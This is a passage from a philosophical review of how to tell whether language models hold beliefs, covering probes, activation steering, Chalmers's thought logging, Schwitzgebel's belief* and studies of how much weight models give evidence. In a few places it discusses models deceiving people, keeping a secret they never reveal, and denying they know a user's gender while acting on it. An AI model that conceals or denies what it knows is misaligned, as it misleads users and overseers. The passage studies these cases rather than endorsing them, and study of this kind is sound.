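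Such tests are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar. If an experimenter changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's other beliefs and on what it is trying to do. Passing such a test isn't conclusive either, since Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also changed a model's verdicts.

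A state that met all four criteria would be a much better candidate for belief than one that met only one. But a state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't specify how fully it must meet them to count as a belief.

### What counts as use?

The phrase "appropriate for belief" could mean at least three things. It could mean that the state has some causal effect, in which case a count that only decides where lines end would qualify. It could mean that the model can report the content, which would rule out a secret that the model never reveals under any prompt, however much it affects what the model does. Or it could mean that the model can use the state in open-ended reasoning, which is close to what Stich thought distinguished beliefs from other states.

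The third reading fits Herrmann and Levinstein's examples best. In the umbrella example, nobody asks the model whether umbrellas keep people dry, but it has to combine that fact with the weather and the person's wish to stay dry. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that true beliefs would help a model trying to deceive people, just as they would help an honest one, so they can hardly require a model to state what it believes. Success on one task would still be weak evidence, since a state might affect only advice about the weather.

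Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, gives another reason not to equate use with report. He distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information available to it when it judges whether those conclusions are justified. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85, but asking the model whether its answer was true reached only 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's confidence, measured from its output probabilities, predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice. The likelihood of a change dropped sharply once confidence passed a certain level.

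Agolli imagines a system that has reached 1,000 conclusions, each of which a reliable evaluator has warned against. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and defective in 900. An internal signal is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the defective ones. If the system keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones. If it gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, it scores 50. It would score 0 if it dropped every conclusion and −800 if it kept them all.

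If the system could not use this signal when judging its own reasoning, it might say that a conclusion was unjustified and still be right to rely on it. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current model works this way. But the example shows that a system could sincerely disown a conclusion while using it as people use their beliefs.

### Beliefs, goals and assumptions

Even if an internal state plays a causal role in reasoning, we must show which proposition it represents and that the system takes that proposition to be true before we call the state a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, we need to identify the system's attitude toward it, because a system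 that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

Chalmers calls the search for both a proposition and the system's attitude toward it "propositional interpretability". His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. Such a log might show that a delivery robot believes a road is closed, wants to reach a hospital, and is supposing that a bridge is open.

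A log of a model's beliefs would need to include inactive ones. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and Chalmers suggests that a network keeps such inactive beliefs in its weights. So if a probe finds nothing about Paris in a model's activations while the model reads a recipe, that doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes, to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This makes the project easier to start, but a count that guides line breaks would probably qualify too, so finding a generalized attitude in a model is only weak evidence that the model can reason with it.

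Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that probes will struggle even to tell belief from acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as true for practical purposes. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances guide what people do, cover many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. The difference appears when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and mostly stay the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on the practical stakes.

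A probe trained on a fixed list of labelled sentences won't reveal this difference. Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start from how a model behaves in many circumstances and use probes and interventions as support. They add that if a mind is fragmented, as Elga and Rayo suggest, each context might elicit a different belief.

This is a strong objection to relying on one probe and one dataset, but a weaker one to examining internal states, because a researcher can run the same probe while changing the stakes and the evidence. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, as it was when Gemini played a secret agent.

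### Judging by what a model does

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein treat representation as only half of the question. They draw five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, relate to one another in ways that mirror relations in the world, and have arisen through some process of selection. For a language model, that process is training. In one experiment on the mirroring of relations, researchers gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples that used only north and east, GPT-3 could also describe positions to the south and west.

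Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. Models sometimes play games as if they had plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be the best explanation.

Eric Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, so he thinks internal states matter only for the dispositions they support. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he imagines two friends who find plaid dungarees hideous and behave and feel alike about them, but whose minds have different internal workings. If people said that only one of them "believed" the dungarees were hideous and the other "schmelieved" it, he argues, they would need a third word for what the two had in common,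 and they would mostly use that word.

Schwitzgebel holds that belief in the full sense includes conscious experience, and he expects no agreement soon about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore proposes "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when the subject is relevant, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. It should also usually draw the obvious conclusions, and this pattern should stay stable until new evidence appears.

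In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, gave iron two different atomic numbers, and finally said cobalt. He concluded that models at that time had beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about questions like this one. Models have improved much since then, so the boundary has probably moved.

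These conditions are easy to test and don't require finding the right direction in a model's activations. But they apply to the whole model, so they can't show whether a particular probe has found the state responsible for a belief*.

### Measuring a leaning between two answers

Two studies from 2026 try to measure beliefs by their effects. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false answer in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers measured which answer was stronger in the models' activations during the reasoning.

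To read an activation, they copied it into a second run of the model in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They repeated this at several layers of the second run. The activation scored 1 for Paris if "Paris" appeared in any of the continuations, and 0 otherwise. The "belief dominance" of Paris is its average score over many layers and positions. If "Paris" appeared for 12 of 20 activations and "New York" for 5, Paris would lead by 12/20 − 5/20 = 0.35.

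| Prompt | Gemma, median difference | Llama, median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer credited to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The difference tended to favour the answer the model later gave. The researchers then repeatedly added an activation encoding the other answer during the rest of the reasoning. This shifted the final scores towards that answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They counted any shift towards it, however small, so the model often may not have changed its answer.

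They also tested whether the models, after 30 labelled examples, could classify an answer's dominance as low, middle or high. Accuracy was 34 to 54 percent, where guessing would give 33. Llama was close to chance on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept representation that emerges in response to an input. This requires much less than any account above, except perhaps Chalmers's generalized attitudes. The concept "New York" can be active even while a model is rejecting New York as the capital. Averaging over the whole passage reduces this problem, but the measure still detects a concept, not the proposition that New York is the capital. The written reasoning is also likely to mention whichever answer the model favours, so the activations may partly duplicate information already in the text. The researchers leave comparing their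 measure with the text to future work.

### How much evidence is a belief worth?

Even a perfect reading of a model's current answer leaves open how firmly it holds that answer. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 1 of 2 tosses and another in 20 of 40. An observer who began with no preference among the possible biases should expect heads next with probability

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2),

which is 0.5 for both coins. After one more head, the probability is 3/5 = 0.60 for the first coin but only 22/43 = 0.51 for the second.

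Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave models evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted

new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ.

The weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses, is w = m × a/S, where a is the effect of the old evidence, m is the number of new tosses, and S is the effect of those new tosses. If the old evidence has an effect of 0.6 and 16 new tosses have an effect of 0.2, the old evidence is worth 48 tosses. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of old tosses.

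Nine open models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they read them one by one, and of 9 to 151 when they read only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave both forms of the evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were also near 64 with both forms. The problem therefore mainly affects models that answer without working out the counts. Li and colleagues suggest that these models hold an answer but recover the evidence for it by rereading the text.

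One proposal distinguishes three ways to identify an internal state. The report notion relies on what the model says, and the functional notion on what it does next and how it revises. The access notion depends on whether the model can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text. This is a narrower criterion than whether the information is available to the model's other processes.

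In the smaller models, the first two notions gave different results. When Llama 3.1 8B read 64 tosses, its prediction of the next outcome followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its estimate of how many heads would come up in the next hundred tosses hardly followed that proportion (0.02). When the prompt simply stated the coin's probability of heads, the estimate followed it but the prediction of the next outcome did not (0.01). The gap was smaller in larger models. It was also smaller when the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, so some of the gap came from the question they asked. They did not test the access notion.

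Their steering results matter for how to test for use. Adding a direction to the activations of two eight-billion-parameter models changed their predictions as much as real evidence had. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the change remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 percent for real evidence. An unrelated passage of the same length did not reduce the change. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change from steering lasted about as well as the change from real evidence. An intervention that makes a model recommend a newspaper in the rain may therefore produce an answer that disappears as soon as someone mentions that newspapers get wet.

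The same method could help with the problem of acceptance. When the prompt told models to *assume* a probability and then asked about the next hundred tosses, none revised that probability after new tosses. Most revised a probability that a source had merely reported. This resembles the difference between acceptance and belief that Friedman and Duede thought probes would miss. The test is imperfect because four models did revise the assumed probability when the question was about the next toss.

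### Three hard cases

The accounts disagree most about states that lack one of the usual marks of belief. Suppose a count of characters decides where a model breaks its lines and affects nothing else. Suppose a probe ranks the right manufacturer of a bus above every wrong one, but the model never names it. And suppose a model gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. These are the verdicts each account seems to imply:

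| Account | Line count | Ranked fact | Denied secret | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria, with any causal effect as use | Passes on use, doubtful on uniformity | Not shown, since no use is known | Likely, if a probe can find it | Whether altering the ranked fact changes any answer or action |
| Four criteria, with use in reasoning | No | Not shown | Likely, if it affects varied advice | Whether altering the state changes conclusions in unrelated tasks |
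| Generalized attitudes | Yes | Perhaps, as an inactive one | Yes | Whether the state works as a belief, a goal or a supposition |
| Representation plus dispositions to act | A representation only | Information, with no known effects | A representation, perhaps a belief | Whether stable goals explain the model's actions |
| Belief* | No | No | In between | What the model says and infers under other prompts |
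| Behaviour first | Too little behaviour to tell | Too little behaviour to tell | Belief or acceptance | How the advice responds to evidence and stakes |

Claude's real line count is more complicated than the one in the table, because Claude can also report a count when asked. On Schwitzgebel's account, Claude may well believe* that the line has 46 characters. But that wouldn't make the state that sets the line breaks a belief, since the reported count seems to depend on a different state.

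The verdict on the ranked fact could change most easily, because Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the activations their probe read. Suppose a model wrongly says that BMW makes the bus. A researcher could strengthen the state that favours Volvo and ask the model where to order spare parts for the bus. If the model suggested a Volvo dealer, the state would be able to guide its reasoning, but it might never do so without the intervention. Weakening the same state in a model that already recommends a Volvo dealer, and checking whether the recommendation changes, would be more informative.

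Giving the model new evidence would be a better test of whether it believes the secret it denies than getting it to confess. The user could mention in passing that he is growing a beard. If the model's advice then changed to suit a man, on health, clothes and sport alike, it would be treating the user's gender as people treat their beliefs. If it kept giving advice for a woman, its training would have given it something more like an instruction.
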